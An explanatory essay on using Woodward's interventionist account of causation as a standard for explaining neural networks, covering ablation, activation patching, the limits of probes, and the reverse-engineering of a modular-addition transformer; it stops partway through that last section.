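# Interventionist causality as a standard for explanations of neural networks

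## Neural networks, interventions and three demands on an explanation

Interventionist causality is a philosophical account of cause and effect, according to which one variable causes another if changing the first, in a suitably isolated way, would change the second. The philosopher James Woodward developed an influential version in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), and statisticians and computer scientists use closely related accounts. More recently, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have applied it to artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and machine translation, as a standard for explanations. By this standard, someone who explains why a network gave a certain output should be able to say what the output would have been if some part of the network had been in a different state.

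Explanations of neural networks need such a standard because an automatic process called training, rather than a programmer, finds the procedure a network follows. Developers can therefore inspect every number inside a network and still not know how it translates a sentence or recalls a fact.

### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many smaller ones, called neurons. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. It then usually applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, each layer takes its input from earlier ones, and the activations of one layer together form a hidden state. The whole computation from input to output is called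 a forward pass. After training, the weights stay the same from one forward pass to the next, while the activations change with the input.

Training begins with random weights. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "The cat is on the", the model might rank "mat" as the most likely next token. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe how the training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions of steps. They say the language models they discuss have between ten billion and a trillion trainable parameters, most of which are weights.

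A hidden state of a thousand activations is a list of a thousand numbers, or a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and a network may store information along it, across many neurons. A well-known example comes from early models of word meaning, where subtracting the list of numbers for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is a direction, and it need not line up with any single neuron.

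Nearly all recent language models have an architecture called the transformer, in which every token of the text has its own running hidden state and each layer adds something to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this for the model they study as

*z*(*l*) = *z*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*)

where *z*(*l*) is the hidden state after layer *l*, *m*(*l*) is the contribution of ordinary neurons, and *a*(*l*) is the contribution of the attention heads. An attention head is a component that carries information from one token's position to another's. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the other token's value the head adds to the first token's hidden state. In this way information about an earlier noun can reach the position of the word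 "it". After the last layer a final step turns the hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

### Prediction without explanation

In the second part of their survey, Millière and Buckner argue that a complete mathematical description of a language model, as one giant composite function, would be useless by itself as an explanation of what the model does in a particular context. Anyone who has the weights can compute the output for any input. But the weights are billions of numbers, and inspecting them reveals little about how the network works, whereas opening a mechanical clock lets us watch its mechanism.

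Millière and Buckner connect the claim that a network's weights do not explain its behaviour with an error they call the re-description fallacy. In its original form, the fallacy is to conclude that a language model could not possibly have some cognitive capacity because it merely performs matrix multiplications or merely predicts the next token. They compare this to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. That conclusion would need separate evidence that no system of hammers and strings, however organised, can produce harmony. The claim about weights is distinct from this criticism, and a person could accept one without the other. They are related because a low-level description, even a true and complete one, leaves open how the parts work together, and disputes about what a network does and how it does it are mostly about that.

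A description can predict everything a network does and still not explain it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on mechanistic explanation, gives the example of a flagpole. One can calculate the pole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow is not why the pole is that tall. The example applies only partly to a network's weights, because the weights help to produce the output, and someone who has them can even calculate what would happen if any given neuron had a different activation. A list of the weights fails to explain because it lacks selection and organisation. It does not single out which of the billions of numbers made the difference between "Paris" and "Berlin", or group those that work together.

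A critic may answer that the list explains the network to anyone who can survey it, and that the complaint is only about human readers, who cannot. This answer has some force, because the full list of weights would pass if explaining were only a matter of stating true causal relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) opens with a thought experiment that suggests explaining takes more than this. In it, neuroscientists can record any activity in a brain at any level of detail and alter it with limitless precision. Many authors over the decades have held that good explanations of thought would still be a long way off. Researchers already have nearly that kind of access to artificial networks, limited only by the computation available.

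### What counts as a cause

A falling barometer goes with a coming storm because low air pressure causes both. Turning the needle by hand does not cause a storm. Causal theorists use an operator written "do" to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. The probability of a storm is higher than usual given an observed low reading, but unchanged given do(reading = low).

Not every way of setting a variable reveals what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* has two cases that go wrong. An experimenter might consult the air pressure before choosing where to put the needle, and then needle and storm would still go together. Or a doctor might hand out a drug that does nothing, while the act of handing it out raises the patients' hopes and helps them recover. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock exclude such cases with four conditions. A process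 *I* is an intervention on a variable *X* with respect to a variable *Y* only if:

1. *I* alone determines the value of *X*, so that the usual causes of *X* have no influence on it;
2. *I* does not affect *Y* by a route that bypasses *X* (the doctor breaks this condition);
3. no cause of *I* affects *Y* by a route that bypasses *X* (the experimenter who consults the air pressure breaks this one);
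4. *I* leaves all other causes of *Y* as they were, except those through which *X* itself acts on *Y*.

The conditions use causal terms, so they cannot reduce causation to something non-causal, and Woodward does not claim that they do. But they are not viciously circular, because none of them presupposes an answer to whether *X* causes *Y*. An experimenter can therefore set up an intervention before knowing the answer and learn it from the result.

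Woodward's definition of a direct cause builds on this. As Eberhardt quotes it in *Direct Cause*, *X* is a direct cause of *Y* with respect to a set of variables *V* if and only if there is a possible intervention on *X* that changes *Y*, or the probability distribution of *Y*, when interventions hold all other variables in *V* fixed at some value. The words "at some value" mean that *X* only has to make a difference at one setting of the other variables. Fuel level, for example, is a direct cause of whether a car starts because it makes a difference when the battery is charged, even though it makes none when the battery is dead. The definition is also relative to *V*, so adding an intermediate variable to the set can turn a direct cause into an indirect one.

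Eberhardt shows that this relativity can hide a real influence. He constructs a model in which *x* directly influences *z*, but no intervention on the three observed variables, alone or in combination, reveals the influence. It appears only when two unobserved variables are added to the set: with the other variables fixed at 1, the probability that *z* = 1 is 0.65 when *x* = 1 and 0.8 when *x* = 0. He adds that no such example is possible if one observes every causal influence. A neural network comes close to meeting this condition, since software can record and overwrite each activation. But an explanation usually mentions a handful of variables out of millions, and which of them count as direct causes then depends on which variables were chosen.

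In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), Woodward connected causation to explanation by arguing that we explain an outcome when we show what would have happened instead if the explanatory factors had been different. Philosophers call these "what if things had been different" questions. Geiger and colleagues adopt this view and add that a good explanation should make some degree of control possible, at least in principle. An interventionist can still accept that non-causal explanations exist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes. Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny that explanations of computations are causal at all.

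### The network as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables together with one function for each, which gives the variable's value from the values of its parents, the variables it directly depends on. A network fits this definition with hardly any translation. The slogan of McGrath and colleagues is that the compute graph is the causal graph: the input is what comes from outside, each activation is a variable, and the weights fix the functions. To intervene on an activation, one replaces its function with a constant and lets the rest of the forward pass run as usual. (They are careful to add that this does not mean that networks reason causally, or learn causal models of the world.)

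In most sciences, an intervention that meets all four conditions above is an ideal. The moon's gravity causes the tides, for example, but perhaps no physical process could change the moon's pull without also disturbing the oceans in some other way. Philosophers disagree about how to treat interventions that nobody could carry out. In a neural network, a researcher can intervene on an activation by overwriting a number. As long as the variables are individual activations, all four conditions hold by construction.

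Researchers in this field mostly use two kinds of intervention. An ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. This resembles the study of brain lesions, where neuroscientists infer what a region does from what goes wrong without it. An interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, gives a component the value it takes on another input.

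Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* illustrates the interchange intervention with capital cities. A researcher runs a language model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", which it normally completes with "Berlin", but overwrites a single component with the value saved from the France prompt. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that is evidence that the component carries information about the country and that the model uses this information to produce its answer. Repeating the procedure over many components shows where such information matters.

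A network small enough to check by hand shows what both operations do. It has one input *x*, two hidden neurons and one output *y*:

*h*₁ = 2*x*,  *h*₂ = *x*,  *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Each line of the table is a run at *x* = 1.

| Intervention | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ablation: *h*₁ set to 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| interchange: *h*₁ taken from the run at *x* = 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
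| interchange: *h*₁ and *h*₂ both taken from the run at *x* = 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

With respect to these four variables, *h*₁ is a direct cause of *y*, because changing *h*₁ changes *y* even when *x* and *h*₂ are held fixed. The input *x* is only an indirect cause, because changing it does not change *y* when both hidden neurons are held fixed.

Without intervention, the network returns its input, *y* = *x*. A network with *h*₁ = 3*x* and *h*₂ = 2*x* does the same, so comparing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two. Ablation distinguishes them, since setting *h*₁ to 0 at *x* = 1 gives −1 in the first network and −2 in the second. A probe, which is a classifier trained to read a property of the input from activations, would not help much, because it could recover *x* equally well from *h*₁ or *h*₂, even though the two neurons push the output in opposite directions.

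On every input, *h*₁ is twice *h*₂, so the hidden states all lie along one direction, and the network stores *x* along that direction across both neurons. The last two lines of the table show two different interventions. Moving the whole hidden state to where it would be at *x* = 3 gives 3, the ordinary output for that input. Moving *h*₁ alone gives 5, from a combination of activations that no input produces. Both are correct answers to what-if questions about different variables. Someone who wants to explain how the network handles *x* has to choose which variables to ask about, and the definition of an intervention does not determine that choice.

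If the weight behind *h*₁ were 1 instead of 2, the two routes from *x* to *y* would cancel exactly, and *y* would be 0 on every input. No intervention on *x* alone would change *y*, but *x* would still act on *y* along each route, as varying *x* while holding *h*₂ fixed would show. Woodward therefore distinguishes total causes, which change the outcome when the effects of all routes are combined, from causes that act along a particular route.

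The distinction matters in practice for large networks. McGrath and colleagues gave a language model with seven billion parameters prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They also ablated each layer, by replacing its activations with ones from 15 other prompts, and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. In one example, when they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed more and made up part of the loss. A small effect from ablating a component is therefore poor evidence that the component was idle, because the effect also includes how later layers respond to the ablation.

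### The three demands

Philosophers and interpretability researchers have drawn three demands on explanations of neural networks from this material.

- **Causes.** An explanation should state relations that hold when someone intervenes on parts of the network, a demand that both Millière and Buckner and Geiger and colleagues defend on Woodward's grounds.
- **Reverse-engineering.** An explanation should help to recover the algorithm that the network carries out and the parts that carry it out, which is the declared aim of the research programme called mechanistic interpretability and, for Millière and Buckner, the guiding ideal of interpretability research.
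- **Grain.** An explanation should divide the network into parts and states that are neither too fine nor too coarse for the behaviour in question, a demand related to what philosophers call proportionality; Geiger and colleagues support it with their case for higher-level descriptions, which they connect to the network's details through a formal theory, causal abstraction.

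## Why an explanation should state causes and not only correlations

The case for demanding causes has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone who can explain why a network gave a certain output can say what the output would have been if some factor had been different.
2. Only relations that still hold when someone intervenes on that factor answer such a question.
3. A probe's accuracy, an attention pattern and a description of when a feature is active all record what goes together in a network that nobody has altered. They can be just as they are whether or not a change to the component in question would affect the output.
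4. So none of them explains the output by itself.

Premise 1 is Woodward's view of explanation, and premise 2 depends on the difference between observing a variable and setting it. For example, if a neuron is highly active whenever a model replies in French, the French prompt may cause both the activity and the reply. In that case, the model would still have replied in French with the neuron switched off.

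A small example proves that the gap in premise 3 is possible. The network from the previous section has *h*₁ = 2*x*, *h*₂ = *x* and *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂. If we add a third hidden neuron *h*₃ = *x* whose output weight is zero, a probe recovers *x* from *h*₃ without error, and the description "positive when the input is positive" fits *h*₃ on every input. Yet no intervention on *h*₃ changes *y*. The same gap can occur with attention patterns, because a head that attends almost entirely to one word contributes almost nothing if that word's value vector is close to zero.

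A probe's accuracy at layer 10 depends only on the layers up to 10, so it cannot show whether later layers use the information the probe reads. Replacing the weights in every later layer with random numbers would ruin the model's output but leave the probe's accuracy unchanged. It would also leave unchanged the attention patterns at layer 10 and the set of inputs that activate a feature there.

The words "by itself" in the conclusion matter too. A probe may well help a researcher find the component on which to intervene.

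### What a probe measures

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey by Belinkov, notes that in information-theoretic terms, training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between a hidden state and a property of the input, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This measure is symmetric, so it does not indicate a direction from cause to effect, and it does not include the network's output.

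Probes are nevertheless among the most widely used tools in the field, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and researchers have drawn large conclusions from them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong assumption behind some of this work, that a model represents a property if and only if one can consistently predict the property from the model's activations. An influential study of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, compared how well probes did at different layers. It concluded that the model recognises surface features first, then syntax and then meaning, the same order that older language-processing software used.

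Millière and Buckner counter the strong assumption with an analogy. Suppose someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right apparatus, an observer might decode the word from the ripples. This would show only that the letters left traces from which a sufficiently powerful decoder could recover them, not that the pond represents the word, let alone understands it.

A probe's success is some evidence that a network uses the information the probe finds. Training adjusts a network's hidden states because of their effect on the output, so information in them is more likely to be in use than information in the pond's ripples, which are not trained. But the evidence is weak, because much information about the input also gets through an untrained network. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that many poorly controlled probing methods appeared to extract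 more from random embeddings than from trained ones. Millière and Buckner add that a probe can pick up on spurious correlations.

Attention patterns and feature descriptions have similar weaknesses. Many attention heads look redundant, according to Millière and Buckner, in that researchers can deactivate them without much effect on important kinds of performance. (Some of these heads may still have been in use, since later layers can compensate for a loss.)

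Feature descriptions often start from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature, obtain a description of the texts on which it is active, and score the description by how well it predicts activity on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a description with a good score distinguishes contexts where the feature is active from those where it is not, but the score does not confirm that the feature has any causal role. They cite a finding that such scores can be high even on random structure.

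### Information that is present but idle

Researchers can test whether a trained network contains information it does not use by removing or changing that information and measuring the effect on the network's output. Elazar and colleagues introduced an early version of this test, amnesic probing, in 2021. They erased the information a linear probe needed to read a property from a language model's activations, then measured how much the model's word predictions worsened. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it.

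*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers that count the objects in an image. These networks divide an image into pieces and treat each piece as a token. The researchers trained probes to read the count from the tokens that covered objects, then patched the same tokens to see whether the network's answer changed. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though the probes recovered little about the count. The probes read the count accurately in the final layer, but patching there no longer affected the answer.

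Many vision transformers take their answer from a separate summary token. This would explain the final-layer result, since information in the object tokens at that point can no longer reach the summary token. The middle-layer result is a bigger problem for anyone who uses probes to decide where to intervene, because a probe-guided search would have missed the tokens that mattered.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Chameleon-7B, a language model trained on both images and text, on two kinds of task. A probe given the whole hidden state could tell the tasks apart almost perfectly in every layer, but this reflected their different wording (such as "left", "right" and "forward" in one). The researchers then trained a probe given only the hidden state's position along one chosen direction, and compared it with 22 probes on random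 directions. The probe on the chosen direction was informative throughout layers 0 to 15 and reached an accuracy of 1.000 at layer 5. Intervening along the same direction also had its largest single-layer effect at layer 5.

At layer 5, intervening along the direction the probe had read did have an effect. But the probe's results alone gave no reason to prefer layer 5 over the other fifteen candidate layers. In one pathway of a second model, BAGEL, a probe could read the property in particular layers, but intervening along the single direction had no effect. This intervention tested only one direction, so BAGEL may still use the information through several directions at once.

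*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reached a similar result with sparse autoencoders. It broke the hidden state just before a model answered "True" or "False" into features and ranked them in two ways: by how closely the probe's weights lined up with them, and by how sensitive the margin between the two answers was to each. Many features that ranked high for the probe seemed to serve mainly as readouts, although some influenced both the probe and the model. Sensitivity here is a gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change, so removing a low-scoring feature entirely might still affect the margin.

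### When activations represent something

Explanations of networks often say that some activations represent a property of the input. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks what would have to be true for such a claim to hold. She takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and states them for a pattern of activations, a property and a task:

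- Information: the activations bear information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

Harding's example is a version of BERT trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. For this explanation to be right, BERT's hidden states must carry information about parts of speech, and the later stages must use that information to judge the sentence. The hidden states must also be able to misrepresent a word's part of speech, so that the later stages treat a noun as a verb. Harding includes this third condition because we want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes.

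A probe can establish the first condition, but the other two require interventions. Harding tests whether the model uses the information by removing it from the activations, and tests for misrepresentation by altering it. If a researcher changed the hidden state for "waltzes" so that it indicated a noun, and BERT then accepted the sentence, that would support the suggested explanation.

Harding calls her conditions building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. Other authors dispute the third condition, which concerns misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it, arguing that representation alone does not explain success and misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. The paper also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. *Standards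 for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the condition redundant for its own account of belief, but keeps a condition of use close to Harding's. Neither paper's objections justify counting information alone as representation.

### Three rungs and a model's refusals

Joshi and colleagues generalise the point with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. The paper's example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around refusal.

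| Rung | Question | What an answer licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusals? | One can decode refusal from this layer. | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it. |
| Intervention | Does setting the activations change refusals? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the result extends to new jailbreaks. |
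| Counterfactual | For this jailbroken prompt, what change would have caused a refusal? | On this forward pass, that change would have caused it. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

Let *h* be the hidden state at some layer and *y* the outcome, either refusal or compliance. The associational question is whether *p*(*y* | *h*) differs from *p*(*y*), and the interventional question is whether *p*(*y* | do(*h* = *h*′)) differs from *p*(*y*) for some chosen value *h*′. The answers can differ because an earlier layer may encode a different concept that affects both *h* and *y*. For example, the earlier layer might encode that a prompt mentions explosives, and this could change *h* but cause the refusal through a path that bypasses *h*.

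Moving from interventional to counterfactual claims seems easier for a network than for a patient, because a researcher can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and everything else as it was, while a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice in the same circumstances. Joshi and colleagues still regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without further supervision, partly because someone has to specify what stays fixed. It is also unclear which activations to change when the question is about a concept, for example whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful.

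The same team annotated 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. About half could be read as making a claim on a higher rung than the method supported. A typical case is a probing result reported with a verb that suggests a causal role. This was a pilot study, and its results depended on how the team assigned common verbs to rungs. For example, they put "encodes" on the highest rung, so a reader who takes it to mean only "carries information about" would find fewer mismatches. The team attributes the mismatches to unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

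### A definition that requires causes

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) include the causal requirement in their definition of mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the larger software system around it. That system may include a method for choosing among likely tokens, access to tools, or reasoning that it writes before answering.

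An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with explanations that make behaviour easier to understand or predict by using idealisations that may not correspond to anything real.

A causal-mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a network and how they interact, step by step, from input to output. Requiring such an explanation rules out explanations by statistical relevance, by purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) and by general law. The correlation between ice cream sales and shark attacks is an example of statistical relevance. The correlation between ice cream sales and temperature is a weaker example, since hot weather presumably does cause people to buy ice cream.

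An explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be wrong, so requiring falsifiability excludes explanations that fit any result. Millière and Buckner have a related worry that probing and attention scores may not give strong enough evidence to disconfirm a false hypothesis about how a network is organised.

The definition is too narrow to describe how people use the term "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses, only the narrowest of which requires a causal claim, and they observe that current work described as mechanistic rarely mentions causality. The definition is better read as a proposal for how to use the word, which cannot show that explanations that don't meet it fail.

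Requiring a causal chain without gaps also goes further than the argument from what-if questions supports. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and using what came after it. An account of these heads alone would not meet the requirement, because it leaves out how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns what the heads find into a prediction. But such an account already gives us some information about what would happen without the heads.

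### Explanations from mathematics and from training

Some good explanations seem to cite no causes. Consider a network without hidden neurons that outputs 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is greater than zero and outputs 0 otherwise. No amount of training will make it compute "exclusive or", the function that is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Outputting 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires *w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0, and adding these gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Outputting 0 on (0, 0) and (1, 1) requires *b* ≤ 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0, and adding these gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. These two results contradict each other, so no values of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* produce the correct output on all four inputs.

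This proof explains why every such network fails, and it also answers a what-if question, since adding a hidden layer would remove the obstacle. But the proof is algebraic, and no experiment on the network's parts could strengthen it. Premise 2 is therefore false as a claim about all what-if questions. Interventionists can accept this and restrict the premise to questions about how a particular network produced a particular output, which researchers usually claim to explain with probes and attention patterns. The restriction does not exempt the probe, because its accuracy is a statistical finding and cannot establish what the network must do.

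Other explanations appeal to training. A model may reproduce a newspaper article word for word because the article was in its training data. This explanation is causal in Woodward's sense because the model would presumably not have reproduced the article if the developers had left it out. But the cause is in the network's past, not in any of its parts.

*Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) distinguishes etiological explanations, which cite earlier causes, from constitutive ones, which describe how something's parts work together now. One can explain why the kidney regulates the concentration of blood plasma by describing how it evolved or developed, or by describing what its parts do, and both explanations are legitimate. Likewise, the article's presence in the data explains why the model came to reproduce it, but leaves open how the model stores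 and retrieves the text. A constitutive explanation must cite relations that hold when someone changes parts of the network, whereas an explanation of where a behaviour came from can meet the interventionist standard without examining those parts.

### Whether prediction is enough

A more practical critic may doubt that anyone needs a causal explanation. If a company wants a warning whenever its chatbot is about to say something false, a probe that reliably predicts this is enough, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. A barometer is useful in the same way, since it helps predict storms without causing them. The recent pragmatic interpretability movement also judges methods by their success on practical tasks.

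Joshi and colleagues reply that we cannot tell from a method's success on a test set when it will stop working. Probes, including those built on sparse autoencoder features, have failed when the inputs changed. If a probe detects something that merely accompanies falsehood in the test data, we cannot predict such failures from its accuracy on that data.

This reply only partly succeeds, because causal findings can fail to generalise too. Joshi and colleagues themselves report that edits to a model can stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and that steering (adding a direction to a hidden state to change behaviour) can go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Neither a probe nor an intervention is guaranteed to work on prompts beyond those it was tested on.

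Prediction is sometimes enough, but it seems better not to call it explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that gives predictions without explanations to an oracle, which we can trust only on outside grounds such as its record. The same is true of a probe. If a company only wants a warning, it can rely on the probe's record and keep checking it. But to stop the chatbot from saying false things, it has to know what to change, which the probe may not reveal. Joshi and colleagues note that a probe can be highly accurate even when steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour.

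### Whether causal relations are enough

Unlike the earlier critics, who think the demand for causes is too strict, some philosophers of mechanism think it is too lenient. According to Siegel and Craver, critics such as Peter Machamer and James Bogen have described the interventionist's what-if relations as "behaviorist", because those relations connect inputs to outputs and leave out how one becomes the other. Woodward thinks the mechanists' own view is too strict, because it would force them to reject good explanations, such as those based on the ideal gas law, for leaving out the mechanism.

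Siegel and Craver think much of this quarrel comes from not asking what is being explained. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure *p* and volume *V* of a gas to its amount *n* and temperature *T*, with *R* a constant. We can use it to estimate what the volume would have been at a lower temperature, so it helps explain why the balloon popped. But an explanation of why gases expand when heated has to mention molecules, because the law only restates that fact more precisely.

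The same contrast applies to steering. Suppose that adding α*v* to a model's hidden state, where *v* is a fixed direction, makes refusals more frequent as α grows. If the model then refuses a harmless request, the added direction explains that refusal, as the hair dryer explains the popping, but it does not explain how the model produces refusals without steering. Joshi and colleagues warn that *v* may mix several concepts, that other directions might work equally well, and that *v* may not act through the model's ordinary computation.

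Siegel and Craver, following earlier work by Craver and David Kaplan, hold that a constitutive explanation must reveal something about the underlying mechanism but need not describe all of it. In their view, adding detail does not automatically improve the explanation. These mechanists accept Woodward's account of what makes a cause relevant and see their view as an extension of it. One of Woodward's examples is a set of models of how the brain retrieves a memory from a partial cue, which leave out most neural detail. Mechanists can accept this example too, as long as the models capture something of how the real mechanism is organised.

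Some of the disagreement remains because it is not obvious what it means for a part to be relevant to what the whole does. A whole and its parts occupy the same place at the same time, and many philosophers doubt that one can cause the other. Siegel and Craver say that neither theory alone can settle this. The problem is less pressing when explaining a single output, because the hidden activations come earlier in the forward pass and can cause the output in the ordinary way. It returns when explaining a network's general ability, such as its ability to translate.

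The argument from what-if questions therefore supports the view that an explanation of how a network produced an output must include relations that hold under intervention. It does not show that such relations are enough. The complete list of weights suggests that they are not, since one can use it to answer any number of what-if questions correctly, yet it explains little. The counting experiments with vision transformers also suggest this. Patching the object tokens in the middle layers showed that they influenced the answer, but, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* acknowledges, it did not show whether they carried reliable information about the count or merely passed on some intermediate signal. The paper recommends also using probes to find this out.

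## Why an explanation should support reverse-engineering

Reverse-engineering a network means recovering its algorithm and the parts that carry it out, which a list of true causal facts may not do. Suppose a researcher has ablated every attention head in a translation model and knows that one head matters for verbs and another for word order, but still may not know what the heads compute or how one affects the other. An account of the algorithm would cover both. A good enough account would also let us predict what the network will do in untested cases, change one behaviour without disturbing the others, or write a short program that does the same job in the same way.

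*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps that reverse-engineering generally takes, whether the object is an engine, a piece of software or a neural network. Researchers first break the object down into simpler parts. They then form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact. For a network, this means describing what makes a part active and what its activity changes later in the forward pass. Finally, they test the hypotheses. If a test fails, the descriptions or the division into parts may be wrong. The obvious parts of a network, such as single neurons, are often a poor choice because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

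Many probing studies take the opposite approach, starting from a concept such as "plural noun" and looking for a component that corresponds to it. Researchers who do this may find only what they thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Someone who searched such a network for fins and scales might well find both without discovering that it also uses the fingers.

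### Three arguments for the demand

One argument for reverse-engineering is that networks with the same behaviour can use different algorithms. Two programs may both sort a list correctly, although one keeps swapping neighbouring items and the other splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Deleting the step that compares two items breaks both programs, so knowing this causal fact doesn't let us identify which program we have. If an explanation is supposed to show how a network gets its answers, it needs more than causal facts that fit several algorithms. A complete list of causal facts would distinguish the two programs, so the argument is against relying on partial lists, which are what experiments on large networks usually produce.

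We can test a network on only a tiny share of its possible inputs. An algorithm covers whole classes of inputs, so knowing the network's algorithm tells us about inputs we haven't tested. Sharkey and colleagues include this in their definition of understanding, which is the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. For any single input, it is easier to run the network than to predict its behaviour, but nobody can run a language model on every prompt, and some situations are hard to stage in advance. The argument's main weakness is that the prediction holds only if the network keeps using the same algorithm outside the tested cases, which needs its own evidence.

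Reverse-engineering a network could also help us repair it. If we know which part does what, we can trace an error to the part responsible and see which other behaviours depend on it. If we can also change that part alone, we can correct the error and leave the rest as it was. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik used a similar standard in his 2002 essay "Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?" But it is doubtful that we can change one part of a neural network alone, because several behaviours may share the same neurons, and later layers may compensate for a change in an earlier one.

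### Addition on a clock face

The standard example of successful reverse-engineering is a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Clocks do the same with 12, so six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. There are 12,769 possible input pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It quickly got those pairs right but failed on the others. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

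With 12 in place of 113, the algorithm adds 8 and 6 as follows.

1. It turns each number into an angle and stores the angle's cosine and sine. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes *A* = 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 6 becomes *B* = 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0.
2. It combines the two with identities from school trigonometry:
 cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5
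 sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87
 These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock.
3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and 60°. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.
4. It gives the answer with the highest score.

With all 113 numbers on a single circle, the best wrong answer would score almost as much as the right one, so the network uses several circles at once. At frequency *k*, each step from one number to the next covers *k*/113 of a full turn, and this network mainly uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, a wrong answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, because eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. When the network adds up the scores from all five circles, the right answer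 scores clearly higher than any wrong one.

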